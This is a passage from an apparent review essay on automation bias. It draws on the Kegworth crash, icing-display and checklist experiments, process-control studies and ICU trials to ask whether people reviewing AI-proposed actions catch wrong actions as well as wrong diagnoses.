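In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored significantly higher. However, a single light has the same limitation as a single button, because one colour cannot properly warn the doctor when the diagnosis is right but the treatment is wrong.

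### Misread electrocardiograms

Hospitals had this problem with simpler software long before language models. Many electrocardiogram machines print an automated interpretation on the tracing. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of tracings on which the software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent the patient received unnecessary drugs to steady the rhythm and prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding, so these patients faced that risk without any benefit.

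If both percentages refer to all the misread cases, about two in five of the false diagnoses that clinicians accepted led to unnecessary drug treatment. In some of the other cases, doctors may have considered the drugs separately and decided against them, while some patients may have had too low a risk of stroke to need treatment even if the diagnosis had been right.

The treatment was wrong here because the diagnosis was wrong, so a second look at the tracing could have prevented the harm. Many of these patients would have been suitable for the drugs if they had had atrial fibrillation, so a clinician who believed the printout could prescribe them while following the approval rule correctly. The case is therefore good evidence that false diagnoses cause harmful treatment, but poor evidence of carry-over.

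## Fault displays and action displays in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have long asked whether a machine should tell pilots what is wrong or what to do about it. Their experiments separate the diagnosis from the action better than most medical experiments do. A 1989 crash shows why the separation matters, although no machine made the diagnosis.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a Boeing 737-400 with 126 people on board was climbing out of London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. According to the official investigation, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. The commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the shuddering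 began, the commander told him to throttle it back. The first officer closed the throttle of the right engine, which was working normally.

The shuddering stopped within a second or two. The left engine had stopped surging, most probably because the crew had just disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically. It looked to the pilots as if slowing the right engine had cured the problem. They shut that engine down about two minutes after the trouble began, the smell cleared, and the commander was convinced that the problem was fixed. The left engine ran at reduced power during the descent. The crew increased its power for the approach to East Midlands Airport, and it abruptly lost thrust 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The aircraft crashed into a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 people died.

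The crash is a good example of a wrong diagnosis that seemed to pass a test, but it is not evidence about trust in automation. The pilots made the diagnosis themselves. The instruments displayed readings for both engines, but no system named the faulty one or proposed a shutdown.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the pilots thought each engine equally likely to be at fault. Slowing the faulty engine would stop the shuddering 90 percent of the time, and if they slowed the healthy one, it would stop by coincidence 5 percent of the time. Once the shuddering stopped, the odds that they had slowed the faulty engine would be 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. But the crew had also disconnected the autothrottle. If that had a 60 percent chance of calming the left engine, the odds were only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. Trimble thinks only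 an exceptional crew would have questioned the link between their actions and the relief that followed.

The same thing can happen with software. Going back to the previous release also restarts the service, and a restart can stop crashes for a few hours whatever their cause.

Throttling the engine back and shutting it down were separate decisions, and the first was much easier to defend. Trimble considers it entirely appropriate to reduce power on each engine in turn when the instruments give no clear answer, because the crew can then see which one is causing the vibration. A pilot who throttles back the wrong engine can reopen the throttle, but a shutdown is much harder to undo. When the left engine failed, the crew had less than a minute to restart the right one, and their handbook's procedure for restarting after the loss of both engines suited only the left.

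The aircraft's checklist did not call for a shutdown for severe vibration unless the engine readings were also abnormal, and smoke in the cockpit was not enough either. Neither pilot had noticed an abnormal reading, so the shutdown went beyond the checklist even on the crew's own view of the problem. Trimble points out that nearly every engine problem in simulator training ended in a shutdown, and that the pilots did what they had practised. This is the closest the case comes to carry-over, because the diagnosis prompted a familiar action. But the first officer also told air traffic control that it looked like an engine fire. If the pilots believed that, they had a much better reason to shut the engine down, and their main mistake was still the diagnosis.

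The pilots had several chances to discover their mistake. The left engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes. Three cabin attendants and many passengers saw signs of fire from the left engine. Some of the passengers were puzzled when the commander announced that the trouble was with the right one, but none of them spoke up. About seven minutes after the shutdown, the commander began to review the indications they had received, but a radio call interrupted him and he did not return to the review.

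### Why ice on the wing and ice on the tail need opposite responses

A status display shows what is wrong and leaves the choice of action to the pilot, while a command display shows what to do. The approval request in the small hospital does both, since it includes the diagnosis of a clot and the proposed drug. The psychologists Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two kinds of display in a 2001 experiment on icing, where the right action depends on the diagnosis.

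Ice on a wing disturbs the airflow, so the wing stalls (loses much of its lift) at a smaller angle to the oncoming air than usual. The pilot has to reduce that angle by pushing the nose down. The Flight Safety Foundation describes three fatal accidents in which the pilots did not do this at first. The accidents killed 134 people in total.

Unlike the wing, the tail on most aircraft pushes downwards, which balances the weight of the nose. If ice makes the tail stall, that push disappears and the nose drops without any command from the pilot, as Deters, Dimock and Selig explain in their work on an icing simulator. The pilot then has to pull back and usually retract the flaps, because extended flaps mean the tail has to push down harder. Pushing the nose down, which would recover an aircraft from a wing stall, makes a tail stall worse.

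Pilots have trouble telling which problem they have. In a survey by Sarter's group, 93 percent of 386 airline pilots said they mainly relied on looking for ice, but pilots can't always see the tail. According to Van Dyke's *Tailplane icing* (2009), a given thickness of ice generally does more aerodynamic harm on the tail than on the wing, so a layer that looks harmless on the wing may be a serious problem on the tail.

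### The icing experiment

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

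| Information the pilots had | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate information | 18% |
| Inaccurate information | 89% |

Accurate information prevented some stalls, but inaccurate information nearly tripled them. Bragg and colleagues report these rates by accuracy and not by display, so the 89 percent figure is not specific to wrong commands.

The table also shows how reliable such an aid would have to be. With information that is right 70 percent of the time, the overall stall rate is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39 percent, which is worse than having no aid. If r is the share of the time that the aid is right, it breaks even when:

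18r + 89(1 − r) = 30

This gives an r of about 0.83, so an aid that was right four times out of five would still have caused more stalls than it prevented. The calculation assumes that pilots would respond to an error the same way however rare errors were. They would probably trust a more reliable aid more, and so handle its errors worse, which would raise the break-even point.

Sarter and Schroeder found that with either display, pilots performed worse with wrong information than with no aid. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues would still consider a command display for situations such as a stall, where a pilot must react at once and is better off acting quickly even if the action is sometimes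 wrong.

This bears fairly directly on the third premise, that belief in the diagnosis carries over to the action. In the icing task, each location of ice has one correct response. A pilot who wrongly believes that the tail has iced up will pull back, and so will a pilot who obeys a wrong command to pull back. If belief in the diagnosis were enough to determine the action, wrong status reports should have done as much harm as wrong commands. They did less, so something between the diagnosis and the action partly protected pilots.

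The most likely source is the extra step. A pilot who reads "tail ice" has to remember what to do about it, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with a stalled tail. Alternatively, pilots may have carried out fewer wrong responses because they were slower and less consistent in acting on the status display. That explanation is less encouraging, because they would also be slower when the display was right.

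The harm that wrong status reports caused isn't evidence of carry-over, because these pilots acted sensibly on a false belief about the ice. Pulling back is the correct response for someone who believes the tail has stalled. The clinicians who treated atrial fibrillation after a misread electrocardiogram also acted sensibly on a false belief.

The command display led pilots to take wrong actions without giving them a diagnosis. A pilot could infer ice on the tail from "pull back", but the instruction came with no explanation. The result suggests that a recommendation alone can lead people to carry out a wrong action, and that the problem for a reviewer may lie more with the proposed action than with the diagnosis before it.

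However, no group saw the diagnosis and the command together, although an approval request contains both. The aid also never paired a correct diagnosis of the ice with a wrong command. That combination would have directly tested carry-over, because a pilot who knows that the tail has iced up has good reason to reject an instruction to push the nose down.

#### Telling pilots how sure the system is

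A later experiment with the same kind of aid varied what pilots knew about its reliability. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the system's overall accuracy, while the other half saw its confidence level, updated continually. The pilots who saw updated confidence levels had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the system's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work.

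The last result matters most in light of Kegworth. A pilott who treats the first response as a trial can recover from a wrong diagnosis, as long as the trial is reversible and the symptoms accurately show whether it worked. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) similarly argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust in AI advice when the system's performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it. But this readjustment depends on a confidence figure that falls when the system is wrong. In the drug experiment by Khanna and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence hardly fell when it was wrong, and a figure like that would give a pilot little reason to reconsider.

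### Engine fires and electronic checklists

The Kegworth crew chose the wrong engine without prompting from automation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, simulated a similar situation with automation, giving airline crews conflicting signs of an engine fire. Some crews had an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state and led them towards shutting down the No. 1 engine. Other instruments suggested that this engine was recovering and that the No. 2 engine was more badly damaged.

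Three-quarters of the crews with the self-sensing checklist shut down the No. 1 engine, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist. The crews with the electronic version also discussed less information before they decided. The experiment was small, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the comparison is useful because both groups had the same fire warning and differed in how their checklist presented the next step. This agrees with the icing result that the form of the proposed action matters in its own right. But the electronic checklist may also have made crews more confident that there was a fire, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

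Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested individual pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show most information on electronic screens. During one simulated flight, a message reported an engine fire, but the other signs that should accompany a fire were missing. Virtually every pilot shut the engine down. Yet they told the researchers afterwards that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire.

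The pilots' memories help explain the contradiction. Mosier and colleagues reported that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. Someone who recalls a fire bell will feel that the decision rested on more than one message. Koehler's idea that explaining a claim means temporarily assuming it is true would predict something like these false memories. Alternatively, they may have arisen only later, when the pilots had to justify a shutdown they had already carried out.

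The fire message was a status display, since it named a fault and gave no instruction. But every pilot learns a drill for an engine fire, so in practice the message worked much like a command. A status display probably protects people only when they have to stop and choose a response. It would do little for a doctor who has given the same drug for the same diagnosis many times, or for the Kegworth pilots, whose training had taught them to associate engine trouble with shutting an engine down.

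The researchers also told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison came from a later analysis of how the pilots described themselves, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that many errors in electronic cockpits, perhaps most, occur when pilots miss one item that doesn't fit the rest of the displayed "story". Pilots can seldom check a reading against the world outside, so they have to check whether the readings agree with one another. Mosier's best-known example is an Airbus crash near Strasbourg. The crew apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33", but the autopilot was in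 a mode in which this meant 3,300 feet a minute, a far steeper descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

The number looked right to a crew who believed they were in the other mode. At Kegworth, the maximum reading on the left vibration gauge also conflicted with the pilots' account, and more conspicuously, but neither pilot was still looking for evidence against that account.

### Poor advice when the problem is clear

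In the experiment that comes closest to pairing a right diagnosis with a wrong action, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights in response to weather, using a computer tool. In one version of the tool, pilots sketched their own routes. A second version searched for routes within limits the pilot set, and a third also proposed a route unprompted. Some of the proposals were poor because tools like this work from an incomplete model of the world.

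Pilots who received a poor proposal were more inclined to accept it than pilots who had worked out a route for themselves. The proposal also changed how they explored and judged the alternatives. The storm was on everyone's map, so the pilots' mistake was in choosing a route, not in identifying the problem. Psychiatrists in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues made a similar mistake when they chose worse antidepressants for patients who plainly had depression.

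Layton, Smith and McCoy did not vary how convincing the weather picture was, so we can't tell from their study whether belief in the storm made the poor route more acceptable. A ready-made route is attractive anyway because it saves work. It also affects the search for alternatives, because a pilot who starts from the computer's route may consider only small changes to it.

In Crocoll and Coury (1990), people had to identify aircraft and decide how to respond to them in a simulated air-defence task. One group had no aid. The others saw the aid's identification of the aircraft, its recommended response, or both, a combination that Sarter and Schroeder later left out. All three formats helped about equally when the aid was right, but the people who saw only the identification did best when it was wrong.

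Leaving out the recommendation did no harm when the aid was right and helped when it was wrong, so a designer faces almost no trade-off. The icing task involved more of a trade-off, because a pilot close to a stall may not have time to work out a response. The result shows that adding a recommendation to a diagnosis makes the aid's errors more harmful, whereas the worry about AI approvals is that adding a better diagnosis to a recommendation makes people accept the recommendation more readily. Also, in Crocoll and Coury's task a wrong recommendation would normally come from a wrong identification, so even the group that saw both did not face a correct diagnosis paired with a wrong action.

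Skitka's flight task, in which students followed about two-thirds of an aid's wrong instructions, belongs with the command displays. Out of 100 events, students with the aid handled 88.7 correctly on average, compared with 83.7 for a group without it. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with it missed 2.4 on average and those without it only 0.2. The aid improved the total score but made its own failures much harder to catch, as the written explanations did when untrained people judged moles.

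### Automation that informs and automation that decides

A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation, including those by Sarter and Schroeder and by Crocoll and Coury. It classifies automation by the stage of work it takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. Diagnosis is part of the analysis stage, and proposing a remediation is part of choosing an action.

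The original experiments used very different measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if performance always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| What the researchers compared with the degree of automation | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
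| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed. This pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only informs with automation that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers consider the step from informing to choosing actions a critical boundary, and recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

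The figure of −0.90 has weaker support than it appears to, because only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments involved researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis. The icing and air-defence experiments did not contribute to the figure.

A breakdown also differs from wrong advice. In a breakdown, everyone knows the support is gone, and the question is whether people can still do the job by hand. Someone who receives a wrong recommendation has no such signal. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice under situation awareness. Of the 11 experiments with a result on situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no relation and two found that it rose.

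So the boundary between informing and deciding has good support as a design rule for protecting people's skills and their grasp of the situation. The individual experiments by Sarter and Schroeder and by Crocoll and Coury are more relevant evidence that people approve wrong actions more readily than they accept wrong diagnoses, but both are small and old.

### Labels and causal accounts

The aids in these experiments gave labels such as "tail ice", or short instructions. None gave a paragraph of reasons, and the experiments did not vary how convincing the diagnosis was. The experiments can therefore show what happens when a machine names a fault or an action, but not what effect a persuasive explanation of the cause would add.

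The commander at Kegworth later gave an account of that kind. He said that the smoke seemed to be coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he believed that the cabin's air came mostly from the right engine, so he reasoned that the right engine must be at fault. Trimble doubts that the commander had time for this reasoning to affect his decision, and thinks it more likely that he accepted the first officer's answer. But it would have made a convincing explanation in an AI system's message, because it starts from something the pilots could smell, gives a mechanism and leads to one engine. The reasoning would have been fairly good on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin's air comes from the left engine.

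A pilot would need to know the air-conditioning system well to find that flaw, and nobody was likely to look it up while the aircraft was shaking. An explanation that cited engine vibration would have been much easier to test, because both pilots could have checked the two vibration gauges. The gauge for the other engine was at its maximum.

Researchers could easily add such accounts to the icing task. The aid would correctly report ice on the tail but wrongly tell the pilot to push the nose down. Before the instruction, some pilots would see only the label "tail ice", and others would see a full and accurate account of how the ice was affecting the tail. If the second group obeyed more often, that would be carry-over. But they might well obey less often, because a pilot who understands how a tail stalls also understands why pushing the nose down is dangerous. In the small hospital, by contrast,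 even the best explanation of the clot would not lead the doctor to the earlier brain bleed.

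## What reviewers check before they approve an action

The fourth premise is that reviewers do not check the action separately. Counting wrong approvals can't test this, because a doctor who never opened the chart and a doctor who read about the brain bleed but gave the drug anyway both count as wrong approvals. Two research groups instead recorded what people looked at. One studied engineering students running a simulated life-support plant, and the other studied intensive-care doctors treating a mannequin.

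### A plant with hidden readings

The plant, which Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology uses in its experiments, keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. It runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red alarm then lights up, and the operator has to identify which of nine faults has occurred and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator normally controls the failing part by hand. If the operator ordered the wrong repair, the light stays red.

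Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds, so the computer logs which ones the operator opened before ordering a repair. The researchers also worked out what an operator needs to check to confirm each fault. The simplest faults take two readings, and harder ones take three or four. For the hardest, the operator has to open two readings and make two adjustments to the plant to see how it responds.

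In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 students on this task. Fourteen worked without help, and the rest had one of three aids. The aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then misdiagnosed one.

| What the aid did | Operators who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed what to do | 7 of 14 |
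| Named the fault, listed what to do, and did it once the operator confirmed | 5 of 14 |

The students knew that the aid was not perfect, and the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the students whom the aid misled could probably have found it on their own.

In the plant experiment, adding a proposed action to the diagnosis made no significant difference, whereas Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong status reports. With 14 people per group, the plant experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Having to choose an action themselves may also have protected the pilots who saw only status reports. That step was very short in the plant experiment, because an operator who knew the fault only had to find the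 matching repair in a menu.

The aid that carried out the repair changed how people checked. Operators using it took about 21 seconds to order a correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. With the hardest faults, they tended to skip the adjustments that would have confirmed the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, operators instead spent more time checking when the aid acted unless they vetoed it. That aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so nobody could finish sooner by checking less. An "Approve" button may encourage people to hurry because it lets them finish sooner.

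Each repair in the plant follows from the diagnosis, and no fault combined a right diagnosis with a wrong repair. The experiment therefore can't show whether people check an action separately from the diagnosis, but it does show how they check a machine's advice when they are able and instructed to.

### Looking without taking in

Operators checked more thoroughly than the number of errors suggests. While the aid was working correctly, they opened an average of 93.5 percent of the readings they needed. Of the 18 operators who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had not fully checked it. The other 11 ordered the wrong repair even though they had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis.

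Operators who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the operators who missed it were still carrying out the check but no longer paying attention to it.

They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom had the aid that carried out the repair. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first described the experiment. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end, and the student then reported which readings they had opened and what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis.

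| What happened | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open every reading they needed | 6 |
| Opened every reading but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened every reading, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

The student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain the decision. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall every reading they had checked, so forgetting numbers quickly does not alone explain the problem.

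Three of the four students who could not correctly report what they had seen said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was much too low, but a normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. The students may have been inattentive and filled in the number they expected, or believing the diagnosis may have changed how they read the number. Manzey and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. But the mistakes resemble those of the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had not been there. If belief in the diagnosis did cause the students' mistakes, a convincing diagnosis could undermine a check even when the reviewer appears to carry it out in full. However, the evidence comes from only three students, and the experiment did not vary how convincing the diagnosis was.

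*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting the evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they know the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference to the machine. In the second plant experiment, six students showed the weak form and one showed the strong form. The four who consulted the evidence but took none of it in don't fit either form well.

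For a doctor reviewing an AI's proposal, the difference determines what would help. The share of doctors who refuse a wrong drug is:

P(refuse) = P(look) × P(notice, if they look) × P(refuse, if they notice)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of doctors open the page of the chart that mentions the brain bleed, 80 percent of those notice it, and 95 percent of those refuse the drug, which the bleed makes dangerous. If nobody refuses for an unrelated reason, 68 percent of doctors refuse the drug and 32 percent wrongly approve it. If the hospital makes every doctor open the page, wrong approvals fall to 24 percent. If it instead makes the bleed impossible to overlook once the page is open, they fall to about 15 percent. The hospital could detect the first improvement, but not the second, from a log of which pages doctors opened.

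### What made operators more careful

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. The students who had seen the aid fail gradually regained trust in it as it kept being right, but they went on checking. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor measure of how carefully they worked.

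These experiments somewhat qualify the conclusion in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Everyone had received a warning, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis, but seeing the aid fail worked much better than the warning.

However, people may learn only a narrow lesson from a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported a 2008 experiment in which some students trained with an earlier version of the aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, while others were only told that the aid might fail. When the aid later missed another fault, 80 percent of those who had only been told failed to notice it in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms.

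The experience did not protect them from a wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 students, 17 followed one at the end of the session, in almost equal numbers from each group. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened all the readings that would have proved it wrong. An earlier experiment by the same research group had shown the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the plant more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of an aid.

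A doctor who has caught the AI naming the wrong disease may learn to check its diagnoses but still approve its drugs without checking them. In the case of the man with the brain bleed, that doctor would check the diagnosis, which is right, and not the drug. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the plant experiments had to distinguish between the diagnosis and the treatment.

Surprisingly, tired students were less likely than others to follow a wrong diagnosis in a 2011 experiment by Manzey's group. The 32 students did the plant task once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid's only wrong diagnosis came at the end of the second session, which was in the daytime for half of the students and at night for the others. Seven of the 16 daytime students followed it, compared with one of the 16 tired students.

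The tired students checked more, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings at night compared with 92 percent during the day. They apparently knew they might make mistakes and compensated, though they responded more slowly on a side task. Among the daytime students, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened only 62 percent of the readings they needed for that fault, whereas those who caught it had opened all of them. Unlike in the 2012 experiments, failing to check the readings seems to explain most of the errors here.

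The result shows that people can check more when they have a reason to, even in poor condition, but it doesn't show that a doctor on duty at two in the morning will be more careful than usual. The students had one plant to look after and knew they were in an experiment. A tired doctor with several patients may have no attention to spare for checking.

### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

The strongest evidence against the general claim that a convincing diagnosis leads people to approve wrong actions comes from experts. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital-signs monitor, and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. After examining the patient, they chose a fluid rate and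 a dose of vasopressor to raise blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, which the researchers had made up. The doctors could then revise their own doses, and they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One of the unsafe recommendations was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking heart valves.

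| What the doctors did | Unsafe recommendation | Safe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Stopped it or asked for an opinion | 92% | Not reported |

These patients had sepsis, so the experiment combined a correct diagnosis with a wrong action. Doctors would have let many more of the unsafe doses through if knowing the disease were enough to make them accept a proposed treatment. They let 71 percent of the safe recommendations go ahead, so they were not protecting patients simply by refusing everything.

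The paper's summary compares 92 percent for unsafe doses with 29 percent for safe ones, but only the first figure includes requests for help. If both figures included them, the one for safe doses would be between 36 and 65 percent, depending on how often the same doctor both refused the dose and asked for help. The fair comparison is between refusals alone, which were 83 percent for unsafe doses and 29 percent for safe ones, still a large difference. Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, or about six if every request for help had led to a refusal.

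Junior doctors asked for help 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. When these requests are counted, the two groups caught similar shares of the unsafe doses. Asking for help would be of little use in the small hospital if nobody senior is awake.

The nurse also tried to change each doctor's mind in one of the two unsafe cases, using up to three scripted arguments. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. A person's arguments were therefore not enough to get most doctors to approve an obviously unsafe dose, but these arguments were about the technology's benefits and limits and legal matters, and gave no reason to think the patient's condition called for it.

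A doctor could refuse the AI's dose and still move their own prescription toward it. Festor and colleagues measured this shift by calculating the weight of advice for each doctor, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. In the half of the doctors whose eye movements the researchers could track, the final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, so few of these doctors can have simply copied a dangerous dose. But an extreme recommendation could still do some harm by shifting a doctor's prescription, and a record of approvals would not show it.

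### Where the doctors looked

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), all the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but the tracking worked for only 19 of them. These 19 looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself.

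The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, but doctors did not clearly look at them more when the advice was unsafe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference could be due to chance, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference. The results therefore don't establish that doctors used the explanations to catch unsafe doses, or that they ignored them.

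The explanations could hardly have helped the doctors tell whether a dose was safe, because the researchers showed the same explanations for each patient either way. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look at the chart, the monitor or the patient more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's advice, so they had done most of the checking and could compare the AI's dose with their own. The finding therefore doesn't support the premise that reviewers do not check the action.

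If that explains their success, doctors whose own first dose was unusual should have been easier to mislead. The doctors who missed the most unsafe doses did choose first doses further from the group's average, but the relation was not statistically significant. There were too few misses to test this well.

An experiment with chest X-rays produced almost the opposite pattern. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 medical students and doctors judge whether 24 X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's answer was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that showed where on the image to look and for which signs, without adding to the AI's conclusion.

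| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Switches of gaze between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Rejected the wrong answer | 51% | 57% |

The X-ray readers looked back at the image more when the AI was wrong, and the card increased this further. They still accepted the wrong answer nearly half the time, and Han and colleagues do not treat the small difference in rejections as evidence that the card improved decisions. The intensive-care doctors, by contrast, rejected most of the bad advice without going back to the patient. Eye movements are therefore a poor way to tell whether someone caught the error.

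Han and colleagues also recorded whether readers zoomed in on the X-ray, inspected part of it closely or opened the card. Their percentages imply that readers who did any of these things still accepted the wrong answer in 33 percent of cases with the card and about 40 percent without it, compared with about half among readers who did none of them. The researchers took the right answers from the dataset's labels, not from a fresh diagnosis, so a few of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

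### Why an ordinary approval request may be harder

The intensive-care doctors had several advantages that a doctor reviewing an AI's proposal may lack. One was that the unsafe doses were extreme. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, those doctors agreed with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" 93 percent of the time. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such clear-cut cases may have raised the share of doses that doctors stopped.

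An extreme dose looks wrong to any specialist, but many dangerous treatments look normal. The small hospital's AI could propose the standard dose of tenecteplase for a patient whose chart contains a line that makes it dangerous. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, psychiatrists choosing antidepressants had a task more like this one, and wrong recommendations did mislead them. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It suggests that people may accept advice because it is plausible or hard to verify independently, and contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied rather little on AI advice. Expertise and an obvious error probably both helped the intensive-care doctors, but no experiment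 has separated the two.

The doctors also had as long as they wanted, and the 19 with eye-tracking data took an average of more than five minutes per patient. The plant operators, who also had two side tasks, usually ordered a repair within half a minute. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people decided whether to accept automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and they were less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25. More information about the reasons for the advice improved their accuracy but did not remove the harm from time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that evidence on time pressure and automation bias conflicts, and that the effect may depend on the task.

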